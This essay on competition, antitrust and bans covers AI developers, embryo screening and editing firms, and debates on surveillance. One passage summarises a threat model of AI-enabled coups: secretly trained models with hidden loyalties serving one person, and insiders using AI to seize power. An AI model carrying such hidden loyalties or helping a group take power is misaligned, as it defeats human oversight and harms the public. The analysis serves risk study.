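Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit what a leading developer can do with its lead. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its previous analysis, from October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The lag varies by model. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached a score that Gemini 3 Pro had passed about five months earlier.

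Other rankings also show developers changing places. Anthropic was fourth and Meta was outside the top four in the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used in November 2024. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. The two rankings use different tests, so only large changes in position are informative.

All this is good evidence that no company dominated by the middle of 2026, but weak evidence that none will. Online platforms also competed fiercely for years before one company came to dominate each market, and the leads so far come from a period when AI did only part of the work of improving AI. The division of power is also limited. Epoch AI reports that every model that has led its index since 2023 is American, so one government has authority over all the companies that have held the lead.

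### One project or several

Some people have proposed merging the leading Western developers into a single project, perhaps under government control. The main argument is that a single project would have no domestic rival to beat, so it could spend more on safety. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms spend more on safety when there are fewer of them. One project might also be easier to protect from thieves than five.

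In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought leaned against merging Western AGI efforts into a single project, mainly because they worried it would concentrate too much power. They also doubted that a merger would reliably slow the race, since it might alarm China into going faster. They were unsure that it would improve security, since a merged project would be a more valuable target.

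In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued that sufficiently capable AI could let a small group seize a country without the help of many soldiers and officials. Anyone attempting this today needs that help, and people can refuse to give it. They identified several ways a group might do without it: leaders might replace staff with AI that obeys only them, someone might secretly train a model to serve one person, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

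Having several developers can block some of these routes. If three companies have similar models, nobody has exclusive access, and the army or the courts can use one company's AI to look for hidden loyalties in another's. But more developers also means more groups of insiders who might try to take power. Suppose the insiders at any one project have a 2 per cent chance of trying each year, and nobody could stop the insiders of a single dominant project. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt is almost 10 per cent a year. Dividing the work would then make a takeover less likely only if the other projects stopped more than about four attempts in five.

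Whether rivals can keep one AI developer from dominating depends on how far behind they are and how independent they are of it. A rival six weeks behind can probably expose or resist the leader's misuse of AI, but one two years behind may not be able to. Companies that share an owner, a chip supplier or a cloud provider are also less independent than they look. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in Anthropic, which competes with Google.

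Having several rival AI developers gives little protection against a government that wants to misuse AI. A president who wanted AI that would follow illegal orders would need only one willing supplier, and might find one more easily among five companies than in a market with only one.

In other cases, rivalry speeds up development without restraining anyone. If self-improving AI gives the first company to build it a permanent lead, competitors can make that company hurry but cannot restrain it afterwards. Similarly, in Gilbert and Newbery's model, the threat of an entrant makes a monopolist spend more, but the monopolist keeps its monopoly. Dividing the work among companies also does not reduce a danger they all share, because an accident at the least careful one could harm everyone.

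Korinek and Vipra suggest helping rivals keep up by making leading developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. In Gan's model, complete openness of this kind would also end the race. But it would give more people access to dangerous abilities, and Korinek and Vipra include a safety warning with their proposal.

### Could an agreement to slow down be a cartel?

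American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is the textbook example. When AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, lawyers and politicians began to argue about whether the companies could lawfully agree to slow down. An analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes legal articles, roughly outlines which agreements would be lawful.

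| What companies might do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Slow down independently | Lowest, because there is no agreement |
| Share technical warnings about attacks, faults and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and plans |
| Test models together | Depends on the details and on whether safety requires it |
| Agree on release dates, training budgets or the pace of research | High, because this limits what they produce |

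The second row follows a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. The statement does not cover an agreement about speed.

Regulators might be suspicious of an agreement to slow down. In models of patent races, firms keep more of the prize if they all agree to spend less on research, even when the invention carries no danger. The common rule in Gan's model is the speed that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which is also what a cartel would choose. An outsider who saw only the slower pace could not tell whether the companies wanted safety or profit. Customers would also wait longer for better products.

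Most of the current and former officials who have spoken publicly see no need for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies might be trying to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing antitrust rules could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

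Their predecessors under President Biden largely agreed. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said companies do not need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that the law already permits genuine collaboration on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too see a place for properly structured safety talks.

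Kanter's point is sound for dangers to a company's own customers, who can go elsewhere if a product is unsafe. It is much weaker for a shared catastrophe, because in the race models each company does better by hurrying even when all would prefer to slow down. An agreement on speed is the kind that would help in that situation, but it is also the legally risky kind.

Ferguson's suspicion resembles David Sacks's charge that Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture. The companies respond that they want something narrow. Amodei has offered to exempt companies far from the frontier. According to Mondaq, some proposals would provide only legal certainty about specified conversations on safety.

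Whether a slowdown would protect the leading AI companies from competition depends on which developers it covers. If only the leaders slowed down, open-weight developers four months behind would have a chance to catch up. If every newcomer also needed a licence and a costly audit before it could train a large model, the leaders would be much better protected.

Companies might also pace themselves without an agreement, as the two firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. American courts generally do not treat parallel conduct as illegal if nobody has agreed to it. But such pacing lasts only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and competitors are not supposed to exchange information such as training plans and release dates. An outside evaluator might reduce the legal risk of sharing information by reporting only whether each company was staying within a published limit.

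Official guidance would not remove the antitrust risk. The agencies can promise not to sue, and courts may find their reasoning persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still bring cases. Only Congress can create a true exemption. Congress could also limit the pace of AI development by law, and companies that obeyed would not be making an agreement with one another.

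## The market for human enhancement and the bans on it

In debates about human enhancement, the rivals are mostly parents who want their children to do well, workers who want jobs, and states that want productive citizens and strong armies, whereas in debates about AI they are companies. "Competition" here means rivalry among these potential users of enhancement, except in the parts on screening and editing companies, which compete for customers.

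### Why a ban might fail

*Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies* (Haiden, 2022) summarises a 1995 argument by Gardner. A ban on research would not be enough, because scientists might discover an enhancement by accident, such as a migraine drug that also sharpens memory. A ban on use would face constant challenge, since people would know what they were missing. If the ban were lifted and enhancement were optional, most people would still choose it. Parents would not want their children to fall behind, and workers who refused would struggle to find jobs. States would also accept enhancement, because an enhanced workforce would help them in trade. Gardner expected regulators to need ever more inventive ways of catching evaders.

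Haiden also cites the philosopher Peter Singer's example of the Tour de France, where so many leading cyclists have failed drug tests or later admitted doping that one may doubt whether anyone could compete without drugs.

Baylis and Robert (2004), in *The Inevitability of Genetic Enhancement Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They find some of the ethical objections persuasive but think the technology is inevitable because of a worldview in which humans are masters of their own evolution. If they are right, people would pursue enhancement even without rivals. But worldviews change, so "inevitable" seems too strong.

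Haiden himself thinks a country could control its own citizens' use of enhancement, because the average person has few ways to evade a determined regulator. He worries more about governments, which could gain an edge by secretly allowing enhancement. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attack, but enhancing one's own population is not an act of war. He concludes that only a world state could regulate enhancement effectively. McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, likewise compares enhancement to an arms race and considers it "virtually certain" that regulation will fail.

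The argument about states is weaker for embryos than for drugs. A government that began enhancing embryos in 2027 would get no adult workers or soldiers from it until about 2045, and parents and doctors would have to keep the program secret until then. Few governments plan that far ahead. But a state that waited to see how a rival's children turned out would start about a generation behind.

### Two families and one prize

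Suppose two children compete for a prize worth 100, such as a place at a famous university, and each has an even chance of winning. Enhancement costs 10. If only one child is enhanced, that child's chance rises to 80 per cent. The table gives a family's expected payoff after costs.

| | Other family does not enhance | Other family enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Family does not enhance | 50 | 20 |
| Family enhances | 70 | 40 |

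The two families face a strict prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 20 by enhancing, whatever the other does, so both enhance and end up with 40 each. If neither had enhanced, each would have had 50.

Each family would gain if everyone obeyed a ban, but each would still be tempted to break it. Enforcement can remove that temptation without catching every violator if the expected penalty is above 20. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty for a family would have to be above 200.

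This result depends on enhancement being a purely positional good, one that is valuable only because you have more of it than other people. Suppose enhancement also gives each child health benefits worth 15. When both families enhance, each has 55, and a ban would leave both worse off. In the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies*, Madsen Pirie regards height and looks as positional goods but thinks health and intelligence benefit everyone, since a clever child may grow up to cure other people's diseases.

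Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that even enhancements with real benefits can leave people worse off if the technology keeps improving. Parents can enhance an embryo only once, so the child's abilities are fixed at the level the technology has reached at the time. If enhancements improved as quickly as phones and cameras, children born a few years later would outclass that child. Sparrow calls the result an "enhanced rat race". People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at their peak relative to others, and he thinks this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

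Suppose in the example that each child later loses 20 to younger, better-enhanced rivals, whether or not that child is enhanced. Both families still gain by enhancing, but each ends up with 35 instead of the 50 it would have under a ban. Sparrow therefore thinks someone could rationally enhance a child and also vote to prohibit the technology.

He says the argument fails if people can update their enhancements, as they could with a drug or a powered exoskeleton. It also fails if progress is slow, because people already accept that the young gradually overtake them. Embryo selection for intelligence can't be updated, but it may progress too slowly for the argument to apply, since its gains are limited by how many embryos a couple has. Fast progress would also give parents a reason to wait for something better, though they can't wait forever.

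### Whether competitive pressure is coercion

Many transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome human limits, say each person should be free to choose whether to enhance themselves. The New Atlantis quotes the political theorist Charles Rubin, who replies that the freedom of some people to enhance themselves "adds up to an aggregate necessity for human enhancement". He argues that once enough people do it, the rest must do the same or stop competing. Rubin thinks transhumanists are counting on this pressure to win over a public that does not yet share their aims.

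*Is Transhumanism Coercive?*, an article in Reason by the science journalist Ronald Bailey, recounts his debate with the political scientist Peter Lawler. Lawler argued that surgeons would have to accept enhancements because nobody would choose a less skilful surgeon, and that a gloomy professor would have to take drugs to be as productive and sociable as his colleagues. Bailey answered that these people would face only competition, whereas coercion means force or intimidation. He cited the Amish as evidence that people who refuse a technology can live peacefully among those who accept it. When Lawler replied that he did not want to live like the Amish, Bailey responded that Lawler could avoid this only by forcing everyone else to go without enhancements.

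Bailey is right that competition differs from force, but that does not refute Sparrow's argument. Nobody forces either family in the example to enhance, yet both end up worse off than if neither could. Lawler's examples are weak for a different reason: patients gain when surgeons become more skilful. A ban would protect surgeons from pressure but leave their patients worse off.

### Do people want what their neighbours have?

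Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested part of this argument in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*. In January 2022 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 6,823 Americans. They asked each person about polygenic screening, gene editing or, for comparison, a course for the SAT college admissions test. Polygenic screening ranks embryos by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, while gene editing changes an embryo's DNA.

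Respondents rated from 0 to 100 per cent how likely they were to use the service to help a child get into a top-100 college. The researchers told them to assume that it was free and would raise the child's chance of getting in from 3 per cent to 5 per cent. For the two genetic services, they also had to assume that the service was safe and that they were already using in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A random half heard that 10 per cent of people in their position used the service, and the other half heard 90 per cent.

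| | Gene editing | Embryo screening | SAT course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral objection | 41% | 58% | 76% |
| Average stated chance of using it | 34% | 43% | 69% |
| More than 50% likely to use it | 28% | 38% | 68% |
| Increase when 90% of others use it instead of 10% | 4 points | 5 points | 4 points |

People are only slightly more willing to use a service when they believe that others do. An increase of 80 percentage points in the share of users raised willingness to use screening by 5 points. If real behaviour followed the same pattern, an advertising campaign that won over 10 per cent of parents would bring in less than another 1 per cent through imitation. The effect was about as large for SAT courses, so it doesn't seem specific to genetics.

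The survey may understate competitive pressure, because respondents assumed that the benefit stayed the same however many others used the service. If 90 per cent of families used screening and top colleges did not add places, a user's chance of admission would be about 3.1 per cent and a non-user's about 1.9 per cent. Users would gain almost nothing over the original 3 per cent, while non-users would lose more than a third of their chance. More people might have chosen screening if they had known this. But the gap between users and non-users would be smaller than the 2 points in the survey, so a parent who thought it through might also see less reason to pay.

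People under 35 gave higher chances than the whole sample, at 41 per cent for editing and 48 per cent for screening. Graduates were also keener than people without a degree, by 8 points for screening. Meyer and colleagues warn that screening could therefore widen existing inequalities. Attitudes can change quickly. In 1969 most Americans objected to IVF, but a month after the first IVF baby was born in 1978, over 60 per cent supported it.

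The respondents were answering a brief description of a free service. UCLA Anderson Review notes that they might not want genetic selection if they knew more about it.

### Companies that rank embryos

The service in the survey is already on sale. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that Kian Sadeghi founded in 2021, charges $9,999 to screen a couple's embryos and works with more than 165 clinics, according to *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. The screening covers more than 30 diseases and traits, including eye colour, baldness and IQ. Nucleus had raised about $32 million by January 2025, partly from Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm.

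In September 2026 Nucleus launched a new model for predicting intelligence. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus claims a 14.3-point IQ gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Without selection parents would get an average embryo, so choosing the best one gains half the gap, about 7 points. With five embryos the gain is about 5 points. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

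The company's figures imply that its predicted scores for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 4.65 points. On average, the highest of five scores is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of ten is 1.54, and the highest of a hundred is 2.51. Choosing the highest-scoring of even a hundred embryos would therefore raise the predicted score by only about 12 points, and few couples have more than ten embryos.

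Siblings' actual IQs vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings, which is consistent with these numbers. So even if its claims are correct, a child from the top-ranked embryo has nearly a one-in-four chance of scoring below the average for that couple's embryos. Nucleus tested the score on people of European ancestry, and such scores predict less well for people of other ancestries.

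A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for American fertility doctors, concluded that polygenic screening is "unproven" and that clinics should not yet use it.

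Fertility clinics offer embryo testing. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, a doctor at a Beverly Hills clinic says that most patients who learn about the test want it, though she is not a neutral source because her clinic offers it. One patient, who paid about $10,000, said she mainly wanted a healthy baby.

Competition for customers is unlikely to correct exaggerated claims in this market. Parents must wait years to find out how intelligent their child is, and they never learn what the other embryos would have been like. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies invest in a safer chatbot because its mistakes cost them money. A screening company loses little from a wrong prediction that nobody can detect, so a rival with more modest and honest figures might lose customers.

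### Companies that want to edit embryos

Embryo selection is limited to the embryos a couple already has. Editing could in principle go much further, and a few small American companies have been working on it. Two of them closed within about a year. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after a dispute between its founders. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough.

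Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu* relays reports that the company has considered working in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder says it does not currently plan to implant edited embryos and will publish its safety results first. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes her New York laboratory, which tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Nucleus is paying for research on embryo editing at Columbia University and hopes eventually to sell editing itself.

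The companies that edit embryos say they want to prevent disease. Supporters expect editing to cost about $5,000 an embryo, while gene therapy for a patient who is already ill can cost $2 million or more. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, believes the companies' real business is improving babies. Tie denies any interest in that. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a three-day meeting of around 100 people in Berkeley, where participants openly discussed engineering smarter and stronger children as well as healthier ones.

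The industry is still very small. Anthropic raised about 2,700 times as much in its share sale as Preventive has raised in total. With so few companies and no product, competition can't yet be speeding up the technology much.

### The laws against editing and cloning

About 70 countries do not permit heritable editing, meaning changes to an embryo, egg or sperm that would pass to later generations. Meyer and colleagues take this number from a 2020 count by Baylis and others. In the United States, Congress has long barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments with gene-edited embryos. Researchers need the agency's permission for a clinical trial, so in practice nobody can lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Laboratory work remains legal, which is why Origin can operate openly.

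He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Three children were eventually born from embryos in which he had tried to alter the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment because nobody knew whether the method was safe. The law did not prevent the experiment, but He went to prison for three years. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment.

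Reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person, has been a possibility for longer. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Many countries then banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on all states to prohibit it. Nobody has given convincing evidence of a cloned child. Cloning offers parents little advantage over other families, because a clone is a copy of someone rather than an improvement. Most infertile couples also have alternatives, so the bans have faced little demand for cloning.

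### Why nobody sells edited embryos

The law has made editing harder to finance. Eriona Hysolli, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics with Tie, says regulatory uncertainty may deter investors. Will Harborne, of the investment firm LongGame Ventures, says his firm is staying out in the near term because of ethical concerns. Chase Denecke, Bootstrap Bio's founder, says few investors understand the technology or how it would make money.

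But if national laws were the only obstacle, someone could have opened a clinic elsewhere. Well over 100 countries are not among the 70, although many have few fertility clinics or no clear rules. Denecke expected his first customers to travel to countries with lenient IVF laws. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, fears this kind of "genome-editing tourism". Haiden, writing about enhancement in general, expects people who cannot afford the best version to buy cheaper and less safe ones.

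Demand for embryo editing is limited in the use where it is closest to working, preventing genetic disease. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an embryo without it. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* that editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people. That fraction includes Ian Watts, who carries a variant that causes a degenerative nerve disease, and his partner. Three rounds of IVF gave them eight chromosomally normal embryos, but only three were free of the variant. They want three or four children, and not every embryo leads to a birth. A few couples can produce only affected embryos, because both partners carry two copies of a harmful variant.

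Enhancement might attract more customers than treating disease, but it is much harder. Correcting a disease such as sickle cell means changing one gene, while intelligence depends on thousands, each with a tiny effect. Meyer and colleagues think that editing for such traits might take thousands or more changes to an embryo's DNA. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia used a method called base editing to edit early human embryos with notable precision. But most scientists think it is too soon to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and any accidental change could pass to later generations.

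Technical difficulty is therefore probably the main reason nobody sells enhancement by gene editing, and it would probably prevent sales even without a ban. The law may matter more for inherited diseases, because the science is closer to being ready. A ban also scares off investors who might pay to solve the technical problems.

Embryo screening also suggests that the law matters. American law does not restrict it, and companies sell it as a way to select for IQ even though the doctors' professional body calls it unproven. However, doctors might have refused to offer editing even if it were legal, because a failed edit could injure a child, while a wrong prediction still leaves the parents with a healthy embryo.

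The bans have not yet been tested by the situation Gardner described, in which a safe enhancement gives some children a visible advantage over others. In Meyer's survey, 28 per cent of Americans said they would more likely than not use editing, if it were safe, to improve a child's chance of getting into a good college. If such an enhancement ever becomes available, far more people will have a reason to break the bans or vote to repeal them.

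## The claim that only a repressive state could stop a profitable technology

Ordinary law has helped to keep cloned and gene-edited babies off the market, but it has not yet had to hold back a product that worked well and many people wanted. Some writers think only a repressive state could do that. Much of their argument comes from a debate that began in 2000 about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). "Competition" here means rivalry between firms, and between states, to be first with such a technology.

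### Joy's call for relinquishment

In his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) proposed relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a whole class of technology because it is too dangerous. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that engineered germs, microscopic machines and intelligent robots would be able to copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread everywhere. Governments had developed nuclear weapons mostly in their own laboratories, but Joy wrote that the new technologies were being developed almost exclusively by corporations, under "competitive pressures" and for enormous profits.

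Joy expected enforcement to be difficult. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests by their radioactivity, but commercial and military uses of the new technologies were hard to tell apart. Checking that everyone had given them up would require inspections "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories, and people would resist the loss of privacy. He hoped to make the inspections tolerable with new protections for trade secrets, and he wanted scientists to refuse dangerous work and report others who did it.

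Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Joy explains that the weapons would have been very hard to create but easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy, so the United States was safer without them. A country may give up a technology out of self-interest, even if no other country does. However, biological weapons had no paying customers, and Joy admitted that his proposal would have to work for much more commercial technologies.

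### What Kurzweil claimed

Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also thought abandoning broad fields would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise.

KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil proposes national defense program for genetic, nanotechnology and robotics technologies* (2001) describes a public discussion at which the environmentalist Bill McKibben suggested considering a complete ban on developing technology. Kurzweil replied that this would require a "Brave New World type of totalitarian government". In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), he extended the claim to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he thought only "a totalitarian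 system" could stop.

In both cases he meant bans on whole fields. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. So he and Joy both accepted some prohibitions and some monitoring, but disagreed about how broad the prohibitions should be.

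The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos opposed relinquishment because people cannot foresee where a technology will lead. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil calls this irrelevant because nobody needs to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger of college laboratories that can make new germs.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), from the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, attacks Joy more harshly. Kurzweil's website reprints it without naming an author, but the institute's president, Max More, wrote it. A press release, More (2000), *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, attributes a nearly identical version of one of the essay's sentences to him. More thought that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them health, wealth and military power. He also thought that a partial ban would disarm responsible people and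 leave the technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

More's conclusion depends on his estimate that a global ban has practically no chance of success. Joy cited one philosopher's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 per cent. If a successful ban removed a 30 per cent risk and a failed one added one percentage point, a ban with a 1 per cent chance of success would raise the risk by about 0.7 points on average. A ban with a 10 per cent chance would lower it by 2.1 points.

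### The argument in four premises

None of these writers set out the whole argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The technology is so profitable that some people will develop it even if the law forbids it.
2. Many people are able to develop it.
3. The authorities can find offenders only by watching everyone who might be one.
4. Enforcement must be worldwide, because any country outside the ban would develop the technology.

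If all four are true, a state that wants to stop the technology must watch much of its population, and some authority must make every other state do the same.

### How much profit a ban leaves

Banning a technology removes much of the profit that would motivate companies to break the ban. A company that developed a forbidden technology in secret could not advertise it, raise money on the stock market or sue customers who failed to pay. Secret development is a more serious threat for weapons, because a terrorist needs no customers. As Kurzweil told Congress in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, a bioterrorist does not have to submit his inventions to the Food and Drug Administration.

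For ordinary products, fines can deter companies without constant surveillance. If a company worth $100 billion could gain $10 billion by breaking a ban, and would lose everything if caught, a chance of detection above 10 per cent would be enough to deter it. But if it could gain $1 trillion, even certain ruin might not stop it, and the state would have to physically prevent the work. So the premise about profit is strongest for transformative technologies.

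Whether giving up a technology is "economic suicide", in Kurzweil's phrase, also depends on the size of the gain and on what rivals do. Suppose two equally rich countries each grow by 2 per cent a year, and one adopts a technology that the other gives up. If the technology raises growth to 3 per cent, the country that refused it will be 18 per cent poorer than the other after 20 years. If it raises growth to 10 per cent, the country that adopted it will be four and a half times as rich as the other after the same period. If both refuse, they forgo the gains, but neither falls behind.

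### How many people the state would have to watch

The number of possible developers varies widely between technologies. For AI, it depends on whether the state tries to control software, chips or data centres. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What the state controls | Whom it must watch | How many | What gives offenders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and ideas | Anyone who can program | Tens of millions of people | Little, because forbidden code looks like other code |
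| Advanced chips | Chipmakers, their suppliers and large buyers | A few makers and perhaps thousands of buyers | Sales and shipping records |
| Large data centres | Their owners and operators | Dozens of companies | Buildings, cooling and electricity use |

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only a few manufacturers use them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a centre with 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes.

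A ban is also much more likely to hold when there are fewer developers to watch. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the rule in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent with 20 developers, 63 per cent with 1,000, and almost 100 per cent with 10,000.

Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining. That is true of software, but developers of the most capable AI models also need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. For now, these models are more like uranium in that respect than Joy expected. Human embryo editing falls between software and uranium, because the tools are widespread but starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo usually requires a fertility clinic.

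However, the advantage of controlling hardware may not last. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years and fewer than 50 in seven. By then, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. The state would have to watch many more people or restrict research into better methods, which is largely software work. It also could not recall an open-weight model after people had downloaded it. A limit on large data centres could therefore delay a technology without repression, but would probably not prevent it permanently.

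### Inspecting companies or watching citizens

Even if governments have to monitor developers, they need not be repressive. They already inspect banks, drug factories and nuclear plants without spying on the general public. Requiring a company to declare a large training run is much less intrusive than banning people from reading certain research, though both rely on state power. More's historical examples of rulers suppressing knowledge, such as by burning books, are of the more intrusive kind.

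Joy proposed a cheaper method, which relies on insiders to report forbidden work. It would work well against large companies, where many employees could report a project. If each of 500 employees had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody did would be less than 1 per cent. But at the same rate, a project of five loyal friends would have a 95 per cent chance of staying secret.

The futurist Jamais Cascio, who debated Joy in April 2000, argued in *Open the Future* (2004) that restrictions push dangerous work into government agencies, extremist groups and large corporations, where the public cannot oversee it. He wanted researchers to publish how the technologies work, so that many people could look for faults and prepare defences. His model was open-source software, whose users can find and repair faults. He thought openness would also make monopolies less likely, since everyone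 would understand what companies were making.

Cascio admitted that terrorists would use the published knowledge too, but he expected defenders to outnumber them. Kurzweil made a similar argument using computer viruses, whose damage he thought was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks.

Both men were extrapolating from software, where a repair can reach millions of machines in hours. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and distribute. If publication let ten hostile groups attempt an attack, and defenders had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be almost 10 per cent. That risk might be acceptable for a computer virus but not for a germ that could kill millions.

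### Whether the whole world must agree

Cascio thought that an international ban would fail because no nation would risk falling behind its competitors, whatever treaties it had signed. Haiden argues for a world state to regulate human enhancement because of the same fear.

But a ban needs agreement only from the states that could develop the technology soon enough to matter. For frontier AI, the most important are probably the United States and China, along with the few countries that make advanced chips and the equipment for them. Each state could police its own companies and let the others check, without a world government. Joy cited a similar plan from 1946, which would have given nuclear work to an international agency. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other enough to adopt it.

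A delay is also easier to enforce than a permanent ban. As with an American slowdown, the leading states do not need the consent of the countries behind them until their lead runs out. But no lead is likely to last for decades, and the leaders would have little time if small countries could develop the technology cheaply.

### When surveillance protects people from each other

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, has made the most developed case for strong surveillance. His vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed in 2019, holds that some future technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world had much stronger policing and global governance than today.

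Bostrom's worst case is a cheap technology that lets one person destroy a city. He thinks more than one person in a million might use it whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The police would therefore have to stop each one in advance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officials. If this cost $140 a person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

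Bostrom does not recommend building this system, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant stay in power. He thinks different dangers need different controls. When the danger comes from millions of small actions, as with pollution, officials can usually penalise people afterwards. When it comes from states that fear one another, watching citizens does little good, and the states need a way to enforce agreements. A race between a few AI companies is more like the rivalry between states than the threat from a lone attacker. But an open-weight model that enabled anyone to make a deadly germ would be close to his worst case.

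Kurzweil thought that stopping a technology would require a totalitarian state, whereas the surveillance Bostrom describes would let research continue by preventing people from misusing its results. A government that let everyone have a very dangerous technology might therefore become more repressive than one that had stopped a few companies from developing it.

### The danger from the enforcer

The economist Bryan Caplan warns that a remedy of this kind could be worse than the danger. In a passage from his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), quoted by Econlib (2008), he guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. If the risk is constant, that is about one in 20,000 each year.

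Caplan thinks totalitarian states are most vulnerable when one leader replaces another. According to Econlib (2005), such a state must let its future leaders learn from free countries or fall dangerously behind, but what those leaders learn can weaken their faith in the system. Rivalry between states therefore helps limit how long a tyranny lasts. A world government would remove that rivalry, so Caplan considers movement towards one the main political danger.

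The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that nobody harmed by such a government could move to another country. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* presents the risk as smaller, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside rivals, internal resistance and social change.

A totalitarian government might also be poor at the job that justified its power. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Caplan's chapter, mentions the claim that such regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better able to deal with those they take seriously.

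In 2025 the investor Peter Thiel warned that fear of technological disaster could lead people to accept a world state that halts science. The AI researcher Katja Grace, by contrast, argues that democracies often decline technologies without becoming tyrannies. One example is reproductive cloning, though few people wanted it. Her argument shows that declining a technology does not always require repression, but leaves open whether a democracy could decline one that promised enormous wealth or military power.

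### When reducing one risk increases the other

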